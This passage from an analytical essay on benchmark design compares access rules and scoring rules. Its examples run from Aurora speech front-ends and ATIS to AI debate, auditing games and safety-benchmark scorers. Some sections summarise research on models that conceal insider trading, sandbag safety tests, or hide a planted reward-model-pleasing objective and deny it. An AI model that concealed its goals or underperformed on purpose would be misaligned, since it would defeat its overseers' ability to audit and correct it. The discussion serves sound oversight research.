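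*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors frequently fail on kinds of lie they were not trained on, particularly when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* attempts a harder transfer, training detectors on simple instructed or roleplayed deception and testing them on situations in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. The Google DeepMind researchers also question whether the insider-trading case is strategic deception, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot. It is still unknown whether a detector developed on planted or prompted deception would catch a model that had become deceptive by itself.

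## Deciding what each method may see and use

Speech researchers ran an unusually clean experiment with access rules around 2000. Phones were then too weak to run a large recogniser, and the mobile voice network degraded the sound sent to a recogniser on a server. Aurora, a working group of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, divided the work between the two devices. The phone would run a front-end, which turns sound into a compact series of numbers called features, and the server would turn the features into words. Because different companies make phones and servers, they needed a common standard for the features, and Aurora held evaluations to choose one.

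### Holding the recogniser fixed

*Enabling New Speech Driven Services for Mobile Devices* (Pearce, 2000) describes the first test, which used recordings of spoken digits with noise added at levels from barely noticeable to louder than the speech. Entrants could change the front-end, but its features had to go into the same recogniser, built on hidden Markov models (HMMs), the usual statistical models of speech sounds at the time. Any difference in word error rate therefore came from the features.

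The rule excluded every method that deals with noise inside the recogniser, for example by adjusting its sound models to the background noise. Pearce, who chaired the group, acknowledged that such methods also work, and the first standard included a feature to support them. By 2004 a recogniser of this kind had made about 30% fewer errors on the Aurora digits than the advanced front-end the evaluations had produced. The fixed recogniser was still a sensible choice for deciding what phones should send. It would create method bias only if someone concluded that the winning front-end was the best way to recognise noisy speech.

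The rule also led to a new method. Some researchers built hybrid systems, which used neural networks in place of the usual sound models, but Aurora supplied the sound models. *Tandem acoustic modeling* (Ellis, 2000) describes a way round this. Ellis's group trained a network to estimate which speech sound was present at each moment. They took its outputs just before the final step that converts them to probabilities, removed the correlations between them, and passed the results to Aurora's recogniser as if they were ordinary features.

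| System | Average WER on noisy digits |
|---|---|
| Standard features, Aurora recogniser | 13.7% |
| Hybrid, with its own decoder | 9.3% |
| Network outputs as features | 7.4% |
| Outputs of two networks combined | 6.4% |

The workaround beat the hybrid system that the rules had excluded. But Ellis pointed out that the network differs from ordinary features because it is part of the trained system and specific to the task. Although every entrant used the same recogniser, this one had added a second acoustic model in front of it.

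### Better recognisers and larger vocabularies

When Ellis, Singh and Sivadas (2001), in *Tandem acoustic modeling in large-vocabulary recognition*, moved the method to noisy, spontaneous speech with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, its advantage depended on the recogniser. Ellis (2001), in *Tandem modeling investigations*, gives the error rates:

| Recogniser | Standard features | Network features |
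|---|---|---|
| One model per speech sound | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Separate models for different neighbouring sounds | 35.1% | 35.7% |
| The same, with adaptation | 33.5% | 32.8% |

The new features reduced error by 22 percentage points with the simplest recogniser but did not reduce it with a better one. Ellis called the comparison not quite fair because the better recogniser's sound units had been chosen to suit the standard features, which he guessed might account for two or three points. Even allowing for that, most of the original gain would disappear. The network and the better recogniser had probably been fixing some of the same mistakes.

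Aurora then ran its own large-vocabulary test, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) defined 14 test sets, covering clean speech and six kinds of noise, each under two microphone conditions. Parihar and Picone built the common recogniser, described in *DSR Front End LVCSR Evaluation* (2001). They limited the vocabulary to 5,000 words that covered every test sentence and left out several standard techniques for adapting to a speaker or microphone. An early version got 8.3% of words wrong on clean speech, compared with 6.9% for the best systems elsewhere. The simpler version that Aurora used got 14.0% wrong, so entrants were improving the input to a recogniser that was well behind the best systems.

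Two consortia entered. *Analysis of the Aurora Large Vocabulary Evaluations*, by Parihar and Picone, reports an overall WER of 50.3% for the standard features, 37.5% for a front-end by Qualcomm and two research institutes, and 34.5% for one by Motorola, France Télécom and Alcatel. Both front-ends met Aurora's target of a 25% relative improvement. The Motorola group's front-end removed about 31% of the errors, much less than the 52.75% and 51.51% that Macho, Mauuary and colleagues (2002) had reported for the two smaller Aurora tests in *Evaluation of a noise-robust DSR front-end on Aurora databases*. A third of the words were still wrong, and Parihar (2003), in *Performance Analysis of Advanced Front Ends on the Aurora Large Vocabulary Evaluation*, judged the improvement statistically but not operationally significant.

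Parihar and Picone tuned the recogniser separately for each entrant, at the lower of the two sampling rates, to check whether the common recogniser happened to suit the Motorola front-end. The Motorola front-end stayed ahead. Its error rate fell from 34.7% to 34.1%, while its rival's rose from 38.4% to 40.5%, probably because the tuning used only clean speech and overfitted to it. The check is useful, but it covers only the recogniser's settings, and neither consortium could bring a different kind of recogniser.

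That restriction mattered more a decade later. In *An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, Seltzer, Yu and Wang (2013) found that deep networks matched the best results on the same large-vocabulary test without any explicit noise compensation. In the talk *Robustness is dead! Long live robustness!*, Seltzer (2014) attributed part of their success to learning the features and the classifier together. A contest between front-ends rules this out. Removing noise beforehand, which Aurora had rewarded, no longer helped these networks and sometimes made them less accurate. Processing the sound first still helped in some cases, notably when it combined signals from several microphones. Noisy speech still had about twice the error rate of clean speech.

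### Debate and the hidden passage

Tests of AI debate have a similar problem, except that the rules restrict the judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending it. To test this, researchers need a judge weaker than the debaters, and the easiest way to get one is to hide information from the judge.

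Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let debaters read a science-fiction short story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but showed the judge only a question about it and two possible answers. Over three rounds, the debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions.

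| What the judge gets | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed well over half of the gap between a judge without the story and one with it. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the most convincing. The judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. This supports the idea behind debate better than the headline figures do, since debaters and consultants had the same story.

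With the story, the debaters' advantage is still only that they know facts withheld from the judge. If the judge doesn't know whether the captain survived, one verified sentence from the story can settle it. But a judge who can't follow a proof lacks a skill, so even if each debater quotes a line of the proof accurately, the judge still can't tell which of them is right.

### Taking the information gap away

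*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions, using 128 questions from each. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, everyone had the same information, and the judge's only disadvantage was usually being a weaker model. GPQA, a difficult science test, appeared in both groups, once with a text that explained the answer and once without.

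When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat letting the judge answer alone but did not beat giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. The conclusion that debate helps weak judges therefore held mainly for judges who lacked information. Khan and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a few tests without hidden text, but in those the judge and the debaters were the same model.

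Debate did beat consultancy on every task. That comparison depends on another access rule, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time:

accuracy = ½ × P(judge is right | consultant argues for the right answer) + ½ × P(judge is right | consultant argues for the wrong answer)

Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is true. If the consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, the judge is right in ½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50% of cases. If the consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 90% of the time, the same judge would be right in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. Assigning the answers simulates a bad case in which training has made a model persuasive without making it truthful, but it doesn't describe an ordinary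 assistant that is usually right.

They therefore also let the models choose. In this version of consultancy, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In debate, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but was much better at rejecting wrong ones. For example, suppose the model is right 90% of the time. A consultancy judge that accepts 80% of choices, right or wrong, would be 74% accurate. A debate judge that accepts 75% of correct choices and rejects 50% of wrong ones would be slightly less accurate, at 72.5%, but would catch two and a half times as many of the model's mistakes. Someone might reasonably prefer debate for training a model on the judge's verdicts, but perhaps not for just getting the answer.

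Kenton and colleagues remained fairly optimistic about debate. They had not trained any model to debate, and the theoretical guarantees apply only to trained debaters. They also suspected that judging a debate was unfamiliar to language models, because their usual training favours answering questions directly. Both objections are plausible, but neither shows that debate would do better if researchers addressed them.

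Later results still depend on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debate game on Kenton and colleagues' set-up but varied the strength of the models much more widely. The overseer did better as its general ability rose, while the ability of the model trying to mislead it made little difference. This is encouraging, but the game assumes that both debaters try to win, so it does not test what happens when two models collude.

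*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before the debate and their verdicts afterwards. The human judges lacked expertise in the subject, and the AI judges were models with lower scores on established benchmarks. The difference between human and AI judges matters because Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges, as stand-ins for people. Khan and colleagues' human judges also did better than their AI judges under every protocol. Replacing people with weak models makes experiments much cheaper, but it may lead researchers to underestimate how much debate can help human supervisors. The 2026 paper also describes results as mixed when judge and debaters have the same information.

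In everyday use there is often no second debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. It also notes that human judges in earlier consultancy experiments made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. If the person could open the source document, reading it would be a better comparison for debate than consultancy.

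### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the hidden information is the model's objective. The best-known game is the one Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and not to reveal this objective.

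Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into many separate features that people can try to label. The fourth team failed. But the teams did not have the same access:

| | With training data | Without training data |
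|---|---|---|
| With the model's weights | Three teams, all succeeded | Not tested |
| Queries only | Not tested | One team, failed |

The game suggests that access made a difference, although one failed team is very little evidence. It doesn't establish which kind of access mattered, because every team that had the model's internals, which sparse autoencoders need, also had the training data. Those data included documents that described the reward models' supposed flaws in plain English. A team that found a suspicious feature could look for matching text, and a team with no interpretability tools could find the same text with a good search. The result is therefore fair evidence that interpretability can help an audit inside a company that keeps its training data, but poor evidence that interpretability alone would have found the objective.

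*AuditBench* (2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours and deny it when asked. An AI investigator audits the models with different sets of tools, which allows many more repetitions than four human teams could manage. The investigator did best with tools that only query the model, particularly those that use other models to generate varied prompts. Tools that read the internals sometimes helped, but several that did well when tested separately added little once the investigator had to decide how to use them. This partly reverses the impression from the first game, where only the team limited to queries failed.

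Some tools also require access that a developer has but an outside auditor may not. For instance, the activation differences that Minder and colleagues used to identify narrow training require a copy of the model from before that training. A ranking that puts this method first would be of little use to an auditor without that copy.

### Plain baselines for interpretability

Methods that read or change a model's activations can look impressive until someone compares them with asking the model politely. A common test is steering, which means making a model write about some concept, or in some manner, by adding a vector to its activations:

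h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction associated with the concept, and α sets the strength. A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidates for v. If researchers compare only different ways of choosing v, one of them has to come out best, and they can report progress in steering.

*AxBench* (2025) added prompting to the comparison. It used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, and a language model rated each answer on how well it expressed a given concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, giving a combined score from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged about 0.9, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders averaged less than 0.2. The benchmark also tested whether methods could detect a concept in text. A simple difference between mean activations, the method behind Anthropic's probes on the sleeper agents, had an AUROC of about 0.94 on this task, compared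 with about 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. A comparison of autoencoders alone would not have shown that simpler methods did better.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found much the same with simple classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They ran tests on 113 data sets under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels, where they had expected the autoencoders' features to help. The features occasionally did better on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Some uses, such as spotting poor-quality data, looked promising until the researchers found that simpler methods could do the same.

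One reply is that steering tests of this kind measure what prompting already does well. AxBench generates its example texts by instructing a language model to answer a request while including elements related to a given concept, even if the result is not fully coherent. The examples therefore come from a prompted model, and the target fits in a short phrase, both of which strongly favour prompting. The researcher also has to know the concept and be able to name it, so the benchmark would never test for a feature that nobody expected, such as an interest in what reward models prefer.

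This reply narrows the conclusion but doesn't overturn it. A prompt is the better way to make a chatbot mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but someone who fears that a model is hiding something can't write the prompt, because they don't know what to ask for. The detection results are harder to dismiss, since the simple probe reads the same activations as the autoencoder. But the probe had labelled examples of the concept, and an autoencoder can be trained without them. A test that allowed no labelled examples would exclude the probe and might leave the autoencoder as the only candidate.

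The ranking can also change within AxBench's own framework. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes its labels from Stack Exchange forums, applies AxBench's ratings to the larger of the two Gemma models, and concludes that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. To check the ratings for obvious flaws, it also prints randomly chosen examples of the steered text, with steering strengths selected to show a representative effect. The conclusion is modest, but it is enough to show that the 2025 result depended partly on the particular concepts and set-up.

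### Writing access rules for a real use

All of these tests could have stated more clearly whose situation they represented. A designer can work that out in this order:

1. Describe the person who will use the method, and list what that person will have. The list should cover source documents, model weights, training data, earlier versions of the model, labelled examples and time. A developer auditing its own model may have all of them, while an outside evaluator may have only a way to send queries.
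2. Admit every method that this person could use, including the dull ones. For debate, that means letting the judge answer alone and, if the real supervisor could read the source, letting the judge read it. For steering it means a well-written prompt. The plain methods should get as much tuning as the new one.
3. If some component has to stay fixed, repeat the test with a better version of it. Ellis's second recogniser took one extra experiment and changed the conclusion.
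4. Where a method uses several kinds of access, remove them one at a time. An auditing game needs teams in all four cells of the table above, or automated investigators if there aren't enough people.
5. Put the access into the conclusion. "Debate helps judges who cannot read the source" is longer than "debate helps weak judges", but Kenton and colleagues' results support it.

Matching the real situation can be expensive, and companies won't always share training data or weights even for a test. A test that gives methods more access than they would have in practice is still useful for ruling methods out. An interpretability tool that can't find a planted objective with the weights, the training data and plenty of time is unlikely to find one without them. If it succeeds, the designer still has to rerun the test without the training data.

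## Choosing the score

Two testers can give the same models the same prompts under the same access rules and disagree about which model is safer if they score the answers differently. A scorer has a judge, a rubric listing what the judge should look for, and a threshold or formula that turns the verdict into a number. In recent AI safety benchmarks, the judge is usually another language model.

### One set of answers, five scorers

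Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the scorer from that of the prompts. They took five benchmarks of harmful behaviour whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect the five to measure much the same thing. They paired each benchmark's prompts with each of the five scorers, which gave 25 tests.

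They ran these tests on 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models, three were "abliterated" variants (altered to remove the tendency to refuse), and six were popular versions that other developers had trained further, some of them for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer. These are the average results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

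| Scorer | Judge | What makes an answer unsafe | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | It answers the question to some degree | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | It doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | It gets 4 or 5 out of 5 for violating policy | about 29% |
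| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

The answers are identical in every row. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave a failing mark to nearly every answer on the other prompt sets, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of comparisons meant to distinguish between models.

Three of the scorers use the same judge model but still range from 29% to 45%, so the judge can't be the only cause of the differences. The rubric, scale and threshold must matter too, but the study did not vary them separately. It is therefore unclear whether the ForbiddenQuestions scorer is so harsh because of its rubric or because its judge is a small, old model that can't follow the rubric well.

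Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how much the scorer and the prompt set each affect a model's unsafe rate, which is the share of its answers that the scorer calls unsafe. The rate's median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when they changed only the scorer and 9.9 points when they changed only the prompts.

This comparison is less secure than the table above. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small. The five prompt sets also all derive from usage policies, so a collection that included, say, long conversations or agent tasks might have shown a larger effect of the prompts.

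The JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this consistency to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. It may also be partly because a scorer that rarely rates anything unsafe gives similar results on every prompt set.

The prompts also affected how much the scorers disagreed. The scorers disagreed most on the prompts from HarmEval, which filtered them with an automatic toxicity classifier, and least on those from StrongREJECT, which chose prompts with specific, checkable answers. Rude but vague questions tend to get vague answers, and scorers differ over whether such answers are harmful.

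For example, some prompts ask how people can use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. A general explanation is unsafe under a rubric about ethical concerns, but safe under one that counts a response as unsafe only if it gives usable steps. Models also often refuse to discuss a sensitive topic and then explain it anyway, which may count as unsafe under a broad rubric but safe under a narrower one.

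The choice of scorer and prompts hardly affected which models ranked as the safest and least safe. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest in every combination, and two abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. But WiroAI-Finance, a model trained further on financial text, moved across nine of the 13 ranks. Two others, one for medicine and one for finance, each moved across six. A company comparing two middling models could therefore find either one safer, depending on the benchmark.

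### From ranking models to ranking methods

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked finished models. They did not train one model in two ways and compare the results, so what their study implies about training methods is an inference. The inference is a plausible one, because methods differ in the kind of answer they produce. Suppose developers train the same model by two methods and give both versions 100 harmful requests:

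| | Detailed harmful answers | General explanations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Method Q | 2 | 40 | 58 |

P has an unsafe rate of 10% whether the scorer looks for specific harmful details or counts any answer as unsafe, but Q's rate rises from 2% under the first scorer to 42% under the second. OpenAI's safe completion resembles Q because it rewards harmless partial answers, so it would probably do badly under the ForbiddenQuestions scorer regardless of its merits.

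Judges also react to style. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A method that taught a model to apologise more could in principle score better without making the rest of the answer any safer. Anyone who already has two versions of a model could test this directly at little expense by collecting both versions' answers once, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did, and running several scorers over them.

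### Scoring "I don't know"

Even with a perfect judge, the designer must decide how many points each kind of answer is worth. Most tests of knowledge and reasoning give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason language models keep inventing facts. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. The paper examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

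The alternative is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Model B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 45.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| 3 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

A scores higher than B if wrong answers carry no penalty, and B scores higher under both penalties. A has ten more right answers than B and 35 more wrong ones, so taking more risk gives A the higher score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 10/35 of a point, or about 0.29.

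The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. If a model is right with probability p and loses L points when it is wrong, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0. To make a model indifferent between the two at some confidence threshold t, set p = t and the expected score to 0:

t − (1 − t) × L = 0, so L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, evidently by mistake.) Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring corresponds to t = 0, so every guess is worth making.

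Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that popular existing benchmarks should adopt this scoring. They doubt that separate tests for invented facts can help much while nearly every other test rewards guessing. They also point out that if the penalty is unstated, no single model can score best under every penalty unless it is always right.

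A follow-up in Nature by the same team shows how large the effect can be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

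o4-mini has the higher accuracy in the table, but GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly (21.8% against 20.2%) when the researchers told both models that there was no penalty and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table resulted from leaving more questions unanswered, and did not show that it was less able to answer them.

The same paper has more direct evidence about methods. The researchers tested a simple way to reduce invented facts, in which a model answers a question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They applied it to four leading models without mentioning any scoring rule:

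| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models score better without the check when the measure is accuracy, but better with it when the penalty is 1. The models, questions and answers are the same under both scores.

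When the questions included the scoring rule, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is a little misleading, because the procedure picked the better of two answers and never abstained, which makes it a different method. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra computation needed to produce two answers and compare them for each question. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time.

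Any fixed penalty reflects a judgement about how much mistakes matter. A heavy penalty favours overly cautious methods, just as having no penalty favours methods that take too many risks. According to the 2026 paper, an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. The paper also acknowledges that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Stating the penalty in the question is therefore a useful test of whether a model can follow a rule about risk, but not of whether it can work out for itself how much a mistake would matter.

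### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Scores based on right answers also rise when a model simply knows more. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this is true of safety benchmarks. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put them in a table B with one row per model and one column per test. After rescaling each column to have the same mean and spread, they found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component (PC₁). Each model's general ability is then

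capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight experiments | 0.89 |
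| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with automated jailbreaks (GCG) | Resisting attacks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

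The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. TruthfulQA therefore correlates more strongly with general ability than ability tests typically do with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure ability. They call presenting gains in ability as progress in safety "safetywashing".

On these benchmarks, making a model larger may well raise its score more than any real safety method would. Suppose one laboratory develops a technique that raises a small model's TruthfulQA score by 5 points, while another trains a model ten times larger, changes nothing else, and gains 15 points. The second laboratory ranks first. If it then claims to have found a better way to make models truthful, the benchmark has a method bias towards scale. WMDP has the opposite problem when researchers compare models by its accuracy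 alone, because a weak model looks safer than a strong one even if nobody has made it safer.

The correlations don't prove that scale by itself improves the scores. Developers of the strongest models may also put the most work into truthfulness, which would produce the same pattern. Ren and colleagues partly address this, since they found a correlation of 0.70 for TruthfulQA even among base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

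A high correlation across models is also little evidence against an experiment that holds the model fixed. Comparing debate with consultancy on QuALITY, using the same debaters and judge for both, can teach us something about debate even though stronger models do better on the questions. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed works in principle, but they don't trust researchers to keep doing it once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite a part of the bias benchmark BBQ that its designers included only as a contrast to the real test. Scores on that part have a correlation of 0.77 with ability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result.

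Ren and colleagues also conclude that if a safety property reliably improves with scale, researchers might do better to work on problems that scale will not solve, such as sycophancy. This is reasonable as long as the score measures the property well. If TruthfulQA misses the cases that matter, a rising score is no reason to stop working on truthfulness. The figures also come from models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

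Later work has partly followed their advice. The MASK benchmark, also led by Ren, reports how its honesty score relates to computing power. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite *Safetywashing* as a reason to doubt that current safety scores can be separated from a model's general quality. They also cite a 2026 study by Gringras in which results on one safety benchmark hardly generalised to others. If all safety scores mainly measured general ability, they should agree more closely than that, so these benchmarks can't be measuring general ability alone.

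### Two scores for calibration

Ren and colleagues also found that the formula alone can decide whether a score tracks ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a(c) is how often the model is right when its confidence is c, then

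Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

Only the first term measures calibration, and its square root is the other common measure, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The second term becomes small when a model is nearly always right. Suppose model X is right 90% of the time but always gives 80% confidence, and model Y is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence.

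| | Calibration term | Second term | Brier score | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model Y | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Lower is better for both measures, so the Brier score ranks X first and the RMS error ranks Y first. Across real chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with low Brier scores but only 0.20 with low RMS error. They therefore recommend the RMS error.

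A score can be independent of ability and still miss what people care about. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper points out that a model that always gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, so it would top a ranking by RMS error. A user who reads the reported confidence might not mind the wrong answers, but one who ignores it would be better served by a model that gave no answer.

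### Air-travel queries and the word error rate

Speech researchers had built a penalty for wrong answers into a major evaluation by 1992. In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) tests, which DARPA sponsored, people asked a computer about flights and the computer looked up the answer in a database. As Pallett (1991), in *Session 2*, records, the US standards institute NIST scored the results with official software and a set of reference answers. The organisers came to prefer a weighted error:

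weighted error = 2 × (share of wrong answers) + (share of unanswered queries)

This ranks systems the same way as a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Model A from the example above would have a weighted error of 80%, and model B 55%.

System builders adapted to the rule. One ATIS system used template matching, in which a keyword such as "flights" calls up a template with slots for the cities, the date and so on. The program fills in the slots it can and ignores most of the other words. The system declined to answer if the template accounted for too small a share of the words in the query. Its developers found that a threshold of about 0.85 worked best in the official evaluation, but they typically used 0.5 when only collecting data.

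Scoring the database answer also favoured template matching over full parsing. A full parser works out the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, but this extra detail improves the score only when it changes the answer. If a caller says "show me the, I mean, are there any flights from Boston to Denver", a parser may fail because the sentence is ungrammatical, while a template matcher picks out "flights", "Boston" and "Denver" and retrieves the right list.

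According to Magerman, template systems came to dominate earlier systems, including MIT's Voyager, that attempted a complete analysis. He gives no scores and was arguing for a statistical approach to parsing, but other evidence is consistent with his account. Seneff's *Robust parsing for spoken language systems* describes how MIT extended its ATIS system to piece together an answer from separate phrases whenever the full analysis failed.

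This preference was legitimate for a flight-information service, since callers want the right flights and don't care how the computer parsed their sentence. Magerman complained that the field had stopped working on understanding language in general. The templates also had to be rewritten for each new subject, a drawback that a test on a single subject could not reveal.

The word error rate (WER) ignores meaning. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, used ATIS queries to test whether fewer wrong words lead to better understanding. They compared an ordinary language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, with one they built to find the meaning of a query. They tried both models with a commercial recogniser and with one trained on ATIS recordings.

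| Recogniser | Language model | WER | Wrong type of request | Error in details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Ordinary | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Built for meaning | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Trained on ATIS | Ordinary | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Trained on ATIS | Built for meaning | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |

The model built for meaning got more words wrong in both cases but interpreted fewer requests incorrectly. It might transcribe "that flies" as "the flights", which makes no difference to a search for flights from Memphis to Tacoma. In another query, the ordinary model transcribed "Alaska" as "last the", which lost the name of the airline.

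The test had only 469 queries, so the last two rows differ by about 14 misunderstood requests, and the difference in details there is too small to mean anything. The comparison also favoured the new model somewhat, because Wang and colleagues used the same model to interpret the recognised words in every case. The new model was also so slow that a test with a time limit would have excluded it. With the commercial recogniser, it took 180 times as long as the speech, while the ordinary model took half as long as the speech.

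WER is usually still a fair guide. In recordings of travel-planning calls from 2000 and 2001, other measures of the systems' performance changed roughly linearly with WER. It is also easy to measure, since it requires only a correct transcript, and it allows comparisons between recognisers that serve quite different purposes. But it can misrank close competitors, which are the ones a benchmark most often has to separate. In a 1999 test of name detection in speech, WER correlated strongly with success, but the recogniser behind the best overall result had only the fifth-best WER.

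Speech researchers have long known about this problem. Wang and colleagues cite a 1998 AT&T paper that found a gap between word accuracy and understanding, and remark that many of their colleagues still believed one implied the other. Almost two decades after the experiment by Wang's team, Kim, Arora and colleagues still described WER in *Semantic Distance* as the predominant measure in speech recognition.

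## Keeping a benchmark fixed for years: how a leading method becomes entrenched

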